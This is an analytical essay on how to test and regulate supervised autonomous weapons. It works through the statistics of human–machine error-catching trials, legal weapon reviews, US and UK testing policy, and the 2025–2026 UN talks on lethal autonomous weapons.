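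The team prevents the most wrongful attacks but also blocks more lawful ones than the person does alone. Its d′ is slightly higher, so extra caution doesn't seem to explain the whole gain. But the difference between 40 and 45 could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 80% and 90%, testers would need about 200 errors per arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one error per six-hour shift, testing just the team would take about 1,200 hours.

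### How many trials are enough

A crew that catches 45 of 50 inserted errors has a catch rate of 90%, but another 50 errors might give a different figure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

*interval = (p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)*

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 50, the interval is (0.938 ± 0.092) ÷ 1.077, or about 79% to 96%. On the example road in changed conditions, where the weapon makes 98 wrong nominations, such a crew might let through 4 to 21 wrongful attacks.

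Showing that wrongful attacks are very rare takes far more trials. Suppose a buyer wants 95% confidence that the weapon and its crew wrongly attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles they encounter. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through *n* independent encounters without a wrongful attack would be 0.999ⁿ. The buyer needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

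*n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995*

Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon wrongly attacks no more than 1 in 1,000 vehicles takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3 ÷ *n*. If one failure occurs, the number of encounters needed rises to about 4,700. Even a weapon that wrongly attacks 1 in 2,000 vehicles, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a failure.

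#### When trials aren't independent

On the example road, 3,000 vehicles pass in five hours. Because the weather, crew and software are the same for all of them, good performance over those five hours is much weaker evidence than good performance in 3,000 separate trials.

Simulations have the same problem. Suppose engineers build 30 scenes and run each one 100 times with small changes. If the small changes never affect the result, they have really done 30 trials, and a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%. When runs of one scene are alike but not identical, a correction for grouped data gives the number of independent trials they are worth:

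*effective number = trials ÷ (1 + (trials per group − 1) × ρ)*

The correlation *ρ* is 0 if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Even with a *ρ* of only 0.1, the 3,000 runs give as much information as about 275 independent trials, and a perfect score shows a failure rate below about 1 in 90. The correction also applies to crews, since the five results from each crew are correlated. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 50 inserted errors are equivalent to about 28 independent ones, and the interval widens to 74–97%.

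A simulation also contains only what its makers thought of. If nobody modelled the cooling unit on a refrigerated lorry, a million runs won't reveal the fault. Simulations are still a cheap way to find failures. In a report on weapon testing policy, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended wider use of "digital twins", computer models that mirror a real system. It also wanted continuing input from the weapon's users, who may know about things the makers left out.

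#### When the field differs from the trial

Suppose that 45 of the 50 inserted errors occurred in clear air, where the crews caught 43, and five in dust, where they caught two. The total is 45 of 50, or 90%. If the army then sends the weapon to a place where 60% of errors occur in dust, the expected catch rate is

*0.4 × 43/45 + 0.6 × 2/5 ≈ 62%*

The crews and the software are as skilled as before, but the headline figure no longer applies. The estimate for dust is also based on only five errors. Testers should therefore report results for each condition separately and insert more errors in the conditions where they expect trouble.

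### Certification instead of control

Mary Cummings, a former fighter pilot, thinks demanding human control of every attack is a mistake. In Technology and Society she proposes two layers of certification. At the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the armed service buying the weapon prove by objective testing that it identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. To give manufacturers a stronger reason to take certification seriously, she would end the policy that protects US arms makers from liability for battlefield accidents.

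The proof is harder when the engagement is more uncertain. In a low-uncertainty engagement, the target is static and well mapped, like a bridge. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets the standard for such targets. It compares the ground with stored digital scenes, doesn't use machine learning, and is more accurate than a stressed pilot. In a high-uncertainty engagement, the target moves or appears unexpectedly, as the helicopters over Iraq did in 1994. For these engagements, she would require a weapon to be significantly better than people at identifying targets, responding to events and following the rules of engagement.

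Such a comparison needs a large trial. If human crews wrongly attacked 2% of the civilian vehicles they met and the weapon wrongly attacked 1%, then to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, testers would need about 2,300 independent encounters for the crews and another 2,300 for the weapon. A large army could run a trial of that size, at least in conditions it can reproduce.

Unfamiliar conditions are a more serious problem. Cummings's 2019 article shows a machine-learning program misidentifying a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in unusual poses. A bus on its side is rare in everyday driving but common on a battlefield. She concedes that engineers can't predict with much confidence how such software will perform in unforeseen conditions, and don't know how to test it for every kind of error. Software has improved a great deal since then, but the recent tests described earlier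 still found large losses of accuracy on new terrain and in bad weather.

A certificate based on the trial would cover little. If 30 of the 3,000 encounters took place in dust, a perfect score would show only that the failure rate in dust is below about 10%. The trial would set no limit on the failure rate in conditions it didn't include.

A certificate should therefore list the conditions in which testers tried the weapon and be valid only in those conditions. Somebody then has to notice when the weapon has left them, which is a large part of what a perception monitor does. In high-uncertainty engagements, certification can't replace supervision, but the supervisor can use the certificate to learn what to watch for.

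The case for replacing supervision is much stronger when the setting rules out mistakes. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes CAPTOR, a US mine from 1979 that lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. Its safety depended mostly on where the Navy placed it, and nobody had to monitor its detections.

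### Judging results across the whole targeting process

Cummings would test the weapon, whereas CNA would judge the whole process that leads to an attack, from planning to the final decision, by how often attacks hit the wrong people.

Its main evidence comes from Afghanistan. After an incident in Bala Balouk in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians, the international force there changed how it planned operations. Planners placed snipers in advance, for example, so that troops would depend less on artillery and bombs. They also studied the "pattern of life" in an area, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake normal activity for a threat. These changes gave soldiers fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell, with no apparent harm to its missions or increase in its own casualties.

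Testing equipment alone can be misleading. A study cited by CNA found that drones in Afghanistan had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of crewed aircraft, though they carry precise weapons and cameras good enough that a test of them would have suggested a lower rate. CNA attributes the difference to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, and says the finding is specific to that time and setting.

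An inserted-error trial confined to the Patriot cabin would have missed two causes of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown. An early-warning aircraft was tracking the jets as friendly, but the Patriot operators hadn't matched its tracks to their own. Planners had also put the battery near the jets' route home without setting up a safe corridor.

CNA recommends that states compare the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons, starting with simple settings before moving to harder ones. It argues that if autonomous weapons proved safer for civilians, the duty to take precautions might require armies to use them.

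However, results in war are a slow and unreliable measure. They arrive only after people have died, and a fair comparison may need thousands of similar attacks. Somebody also has to find out who the dead were. In the case of the girls with sickles, the district police told the soldiers of their mistake an hour later. If a weapon attacks where no communications link or patrol can reach, the army may record only that a target was destroyed.

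The Afghan figures compare one period with another, so other changes in the war may explain part of the fall. A low rate at sea doesn't show what the rate would be in a town. Trials with inserted errors avoid some of these problems, because the testers know the truth and nobody gets hurt. The best use of combat records is to check whether the predictions from these trials hold.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

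States can require this kind of evidence through the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States isn't, but reviews its weapons under its own policies.

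CNA notes that these reviews normally consider how and where an army could reasonably use the weapon. For a supervised autonomous weapon, they also need to consider the supervisor. A lawyer can't judge such a weapon just from knowing that a person approves every attack, because that was true of both approvers in the road example, and the deferential one let through more than three times as many wrongful attacks as the attentive one.

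A useful file for the reviewer would contain:

- the weapon's error rates for each kind of object and condition, with the number of independent trials behind them;
- the share of inserted errors that ordinary crews caught in time, and how many weapons each crew was supervising;
- what the operator sees, including over a weak link, and how long she has to act;
- the crew's training, shift length and instructions on when to stop the weapon;
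- what the weapon does when the link fails.

If the weapon is acceptable only because operators catch most of its errors, then the lawyer is also approving the display, the staffing and the training. An army that later gives each operator eight drones instead of two has materially changed the weapon, even if the software stays the same.

#### When an update requires a new review

Article 36 doesn't mention software updates, but the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. The directive also requires officials to monitor whether a change in the design or the environment calls for more testing. This covers a weapon that moves from open desert to a town, even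 if its software is unchanged.

Deciding what counts as a substantial difference is harder for machine learning than for ordinary software, because a small change can have large effects. The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) states that training on the same data several times can produce different models, and tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit different hardware.

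An update that improves the software can still make supervision worse. Suppose the old version misread 20 kinds of vehicle and the crews had learned to look out for them. The new version fixes 15 of these but misreads 5 others. It misreads 10 kinds instead of 20, but the crews haven't learned to look out for 5 of them, so their old catch rate no longer applies.

A sensible rule would be to rerun the recorded errors after every retraining, since this needs no crew, and to repeat the joint trial whenever the pattern of errors changes. The recordings can't be the only test because engineers will have tuned the software to pass them. A full trial after every update is unrealistic in a war where engineers update drones every week. An army could instead keep the updated weapon under tighter limits, such as requiring approval for every attack, until crews have completed a new trial.

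### Testing in the United States and Britain

American rules already call for much of this. The Department of Defense's manual, which took effect in December 2024, requires testers to evaluate an AI model together with the rest of the system and with the human–machine team, and to consider usability, response times and workload. Testers must also keep a separate set of test data withheld from the developers. The test data must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs, which comes close to inserting errors.

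The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which engineers train software on labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature. The manual would therefore only partly cover a weapon that used either to choose its tactics.

In 2025 the Pentagon added two guidebooks on testing during development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) came out in February, and one on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September.

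It is less clear how much confidence the tests must provide. CNAS (2023) notes that the Department of Defense directive once said testing and training would "ensure" that weapons work as intended, and since 2023 has said they will "provide sufficient confidence". The new wording is more accurate, because no number of successful trials can ensure that a weapon will always work as intended. But "sufficient confidence" means little without a number, such as 95% confidence that the rate of wrongful attacks is below 1 in 1,000 encounters. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

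Britain publishes less about its methods. The Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its rules on dependable AI, in November 2024, but it doesn't appear to have published results from any trial that tested an autonomous weapon and its operators together.

#### Fewer testers

The office that oversees operational testing was shrinking while the American rules were becoming more demanding. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to assess independently how weapons perform in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and any functions the law didn't require.

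GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's authorised civilian positions by area. They total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare team went from 19 positions to 4, then 5. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly for reasons other than the staffing cuts.

Remaining staff told the GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, or programmes outside their expertise. They thought this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. CBS News reports that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that supplied the office with analysts, received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office.

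New autonomous weapons may get even less scrutiny if they go through the Pentagon's fast-track process. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts were on the office's oversight list in February 2026. Staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests. The auditors describe this as a risk and do not identify a case where a dangerous fault slipped through. Joint trials need many crews, long shifts and people to analyse the recordings, so a short-staffed office will struggle to check that they happen.

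Checking has also become harder for outsiders. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says that the office has put its annual reports, including ones that had been public for years, behind a login for cardholders. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from them. That is a real danger, since an enemy who knew the conditions in which a weapon misreads its surroundings would also know how to fool it. But Congress has used these reports to decide which weapons to fund, and two of its members have demanded an explanation. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, although the links to them were gone, and has posted its own.

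## What international talks and military policies require

None of the main international or national texts requires a person to approve every attack by an autonomous weapon, or to check whether the weapon is interpreting its surroundings correctly. Most rely on limits set before launch, testing, and some way to switch the weapon off.

States negotiate over these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) drafted "elements of an instrument", which left open whether the result would be a binding treaty. The group decided by consensus, so a single state could block any proposed wording.

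### The draft of December 2025

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS sets out what delegates had provisionally agreed by 18 December 2025. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It lists measures that states "should" take to achieve this judgement and control, but doesn't define the phrase.

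Under one measure, a person should assess the legal obligations, including those raised by how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The person can do this before launch and doesn't have to approve each attack. Under another, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects". Read literally, that term excludes soldiers, but campaigners still ask for a ban on targeting people, so they evidently don't read it that way.

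Under the measure on stopping the weapon, states should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" build in a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. Because of the "or", a timer would satisfy the measure even if nobody had the power to stop an attack. On the example road, a drone that shut itself down after 20 minutes would comply, but if conditions had changed at launch, it would make about 20 wrongful attacks first. The measure also sets no time limit for "timely", and deactivation within 30 seconds would be too slow for a drone that is 20 seconds from its target.

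The draft would also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission. This protects against a weapon that adds to its own list of targets, but not against misperception. The drones that attacked refrigerated lorries after sunset mistook them for military trucks, and their instructions were to attack military trucks, so their mission parameters had not changed.

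The rule that comes closest to dealing with misperception prohibits states from using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law (IHL) requires. A commander who had tested the drones only in daylight couldn't properly anticipate what they would do in the dark. The rule could therefore have prevented the attacks on the lorries, but only if the commander had realised that darkness mattered.

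The draft also calls for realistic testing, training, "understandable" interfaces and measures against automation bias, without setting a standard for any of them. An interface that shows a red box labelled "military truck, 91%" is understandable, but it gives the operator nothing to check the label against.

### What changed by September 2026

The group adopted its final report on Friday 4 September 2026, after a week of late changes. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records several states' views on the report. Austria regretted that negotiators had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

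| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", with people exercising the control |
| Predictability | Not mentioned | "Predictable, reliable and traceable" in the draft of 3 September, which dropped "explainable" |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | Deleted from the draft of 3 September |
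| Legal review of modified weapons | States should carry it out | Left for later talks |
| The weapon changing its own mission parameters | Not significantly, without a person | Still in the text on the last afternoon, but on France's list of missing elements a week later |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Missing, according to Panama |

Negotiators were still working on the evening of 4 September, so the wording of the 3 September draft may have changed again before adoption. The entry on mission parameters is the hardest to interpret, because Turkey cited a paragraph on them hours before adoption. Either the group then removed that paragraph, or France meant that it needed more detail.

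#### Predictable, but not explainable

Delegates added the language on predictability during 2026. By 1 September the draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to Human Rights Watch's statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The group's chair acknowledged, in a United Nations transcript, that some delegations had problems with these terms while others considered them a crucial condition for lawful use.

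The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, includes proposed definitions from a representative of Nottingham University:

- **Traceability** is recording and being able to reconstruct the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- **Reliability** is the probability that it functions correctly.
- **Predictability** is being able to anticipate its behaviour in foreseeable conditions.
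- **Explainability** is being able to understand its inputs, outputs and behaviour in those conditions.

In the case of the refrigerated lorries, traceability would help investigators find out afterwards that the software had relied on the hot patch above the cab. Explainability might have let the supervisor discover this before the first attack. Chile and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots objected to its removal from the list. The removal may matter less than they fear, since in some experiments explanations made people more willing to accept bad advice. A supervisor gains more from evidence she can check, such as an independent picture, but neither version of the list requires such evidence.

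When the chair presented the adopted report, he mentioned none of the four terms and summarised this part as a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances.

#### "As feasible"

The 3 September draft also added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on how people exercise judgement. Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference and could excuse unmonitored attacks in intense fighting on the grounds that monitoring wasn't feasible. Stop Killer Robots feared that states would treat the measures for human control as a list of options.

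The word "feasible" is already part of the law, since the duty of precautions requires only feasible steps. But Sri Lanka has a point about who decides what is feasible. An army that assigns ten drones to one operator has made it infeasible for her to watch them all, and it shouldn't be able to use that as an excuse.

#### Which weapons the text covers

The adopted definition covers weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without human intervention. The legal scholar Aurel Sari writes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that "operating together" is looser than the earlier "functionally integrated". In a military network, one sensor may find a target, a second confirm it and a third component attack it, and the combination may differ from one attack to the next. The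 chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing. If Sari is right, states may have to review sensors and analysis software that aren't weapons in themselves, which would help to find misperceptions that begin outside the weapon.

According to a United Nations transcript from the last afternoon, the chair understood another part of the definition to cover weapons that choose targets from a category people specify. The chair distinguished such a category from a specific group that people have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. A drone sent to attack "the military trucks on this road" is therefore covered, while one sent after a convoy that an operator has picked out apparently isn't. The second drone can still lose the convoy behind a building and attack a bus, so rules based on this definition will not cover some weapons that can make the same mistakes.

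### The argument over "human control"

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected to the word "control", arguing that "human control" is a new term that international humanitarian law doesn't require and that states understand differently. It also opposed combining control and judgement "in a single package", saying this would leave even more room for interpretation. It wanted the group to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures that help states carry them out.

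In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the delegation's other reasons. No fixed threshold suits every weapon, since a defensive counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less live human input than a loitering munition over a city. Fixed standards could also put armed forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them. Focusing too much on technical control of machines could obscure the responsibility of commanders and operators.

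More than 70 states at the same session supported a binding standard of human control. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that the concept of human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon violates the law.

The American complaint about vagueness is fair, but "good faith human judgement and care" is no clearer. People can act in good faith and still be badly informed. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 acted in good faith and launched the missile themselves, so they would probably have met both the American standard and a simple standard of human control. Neither standard requires operators to have the information they need to recognise an aircraft, which this crew lacked.

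The group settled on "control and human judgment". Italy welcomed the recognition that people exercise both "directly or indirectly". If indirect control includes setting the target type before launch, then the commander who sent the drones to the road was still in control when they attacked the refrigerated lorries. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The United States accepted the compromise and called the paragraphs on control and judgement a critical advance, but its warning that states would read such terms differently applies to them too.

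### The US directive

The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. The Lieber Institute article from May 2026 still treats the 2023 version as current, and Sari (2026) cites the same version in a working paper.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A commander can exercise this judgment when deciding to launch, so the directive doesn't require anyone to approve each attack.

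New autonomous weapons generally need two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. Two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon each time. The directive exempts some weapons from these reviews, including supervised systems that protect crewed bases and ships from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not at people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

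The directive requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A supervisor could learn from the status feedback that a camera had failed, but not necessarily that a working camera's software had started to mislabel lorries.

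The Lieber Institute article says the directive means, in practice, that people must be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions when necessary. This goes further than the directive itself. The directive defines "operator-supervised" weapons, which let a person intervene and end an attack, as one kind of autonomous weapon, so other kinds need not allow this. Its rule on attacks that overrun their intended time wouldn't have stopped the drones at sunset, because they attacked the wrong vehicles on the intended road and within the intended time.

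Suppliers have tried to add their own limits. In a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon resisted contract terms restricting fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and insisted on "any lawful use". The Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

### Britain, Russia and others

British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence explained that this could mean live supervision or limits set in advance. The policy could therefore allow both a weapon whose operator can veto an attack and one that loses contact with its commander after he or she programs a search area.

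Britain also wants to find and attack targets faster. Its 2025 Strategic Defence Review planned a "digital targeting web" for 2027 that would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. The web could give an approver a second source to check against, which is what she most needs. It could also send her more target nominations than she can check, and the policy sets no minimum time for checking each one.

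Russia accepts the term "human control". In September its delegation said such control was important for complying with international humanitarian law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. The delegation saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States resists the term, but like Russia it leaves the amount of supervision to the army using the weapon.

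Other states differ more in substance. Austria wants humans to always remain in control and called for a new protocol to the CCW. France supports prohibiting some weapons and regulating others. It would like negotiations but was ready to accept less. India worries about stigmatising new technology and asked for more time to deliberate. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, doesn't want the experts' work to lead to a binding treaty.

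| Text or position | Approval of each attack | Power to stop an attack | Monitoring of perception | Limits and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN draft, December 2025 | No | Optional, since self-deactivation is enough | No | States "should" do both |
| UN report, September 2026 | No | Deactivation was in the final week's draft | No | Both, with the details of testing left for later |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Only in operator-supervised weapons | Only feedback on the system's status | Both, plus senior review |
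| British policy | No | Optional, if limits are set in advance | No | Both, but limits can replace live supervision |
| Russian position | Left to each state | Left to each state | Left to each state | Left to each state |
| Human Rights Watch, September 2026 | No | Yes, an ability to deactivate the weapon | No, but the weapon must be explainable | Both, and no weapons that target people |

The approval column is empty because these texts deal with weapons that can attack without human intervention, and requiring people to approve every attack would in effect ban using them that way. The lack of any duty to monitor perception is harder to justify, because monitoring is compatible with autonomy. A state could let a weapon choose its own targets and still require someone to check regularly that it can tell a bus from a truck.

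### Is existing law enough?

The United States argues that IHL already requires human judgement in distinguishing civilians, weighing harm and taking precautions. On this view, a new treaty would add disputed terms to duties that already bind every army. Russia argues similarly, and claims that autonomous weapons reduce harm. That claim needs evidence, such as a comparison of wrongful attacks by these weapons and by people.

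The ICRC and Human Rights Watch want more specific rules. An ICRC (2026) working paper proposes banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the rest to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and military radars. These limits on what a weapon may attack would remove the cases in which software is least able to help, such as deciding whether a soldier is surrendering. They would also rule out attacks on civilian lorries that an army has requisitioned, so nobody would have a reason to write a target profile that ordinary lorries match. But a military truck is a military objective by nature, so the drones could still have mistaken refrigerated lorries for lawful targets.

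Much of the disagreement is about whether existing law already requires someone to monitor an attack. An attacker must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but that duty protects civilians only if someone can find out that it is unlawful. Boulanin and colleagues think the law requires live supervision in nearly every setting, while Turkey's statement suggests that it does not. If Boulanin and colleagues are right, law-abiding states would lose little by making the requirement explicit. If they are wrong, a commander can lawfully leave an attack unsupervised, even though no one may then learn that it should be called off.

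The best American reply is that a single written rule would fit some weapons badly. That is a good reason to vary the rules by setting, but a much weaker one for having no written rule about supervision. For example, the rules could require live supervision over towns and roads but not for a mine in deep water.

### The November Review Conference

The experts' report went to a conference of all the CCW's parties in November 2026. Support for negotiating a treaty was broad. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October and describes two proposed timetables. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

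Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded in September that the experts' report didn't fully reflect their progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject wouldn't resolve anything. The United States wanted a multiyear mandate with more sessions and subgroups for legal and technical questions.

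The conference ended shortly before 5am on Saturday 21 November. Most states wanted a mandate for a binding treaty but couldn't overcome Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to the United States as well as Russia. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, without deciding whether it will have legal force.

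That is weaker than a mandate to negotiate a treaty but stronger than the previous mandate, which called only for elements of an instrument. Any of the 128 parties can still block the result.

France and the United States have both named the review of modified weapons as unfinished work, so the experts may be able to make progress on it. France also wants them to work out the technical details of testing. Those details could naturally include a requirement for evidence that ordinary crews catch a weapon's errors in time, which the experts could adopt without agreeing on what "control" means.
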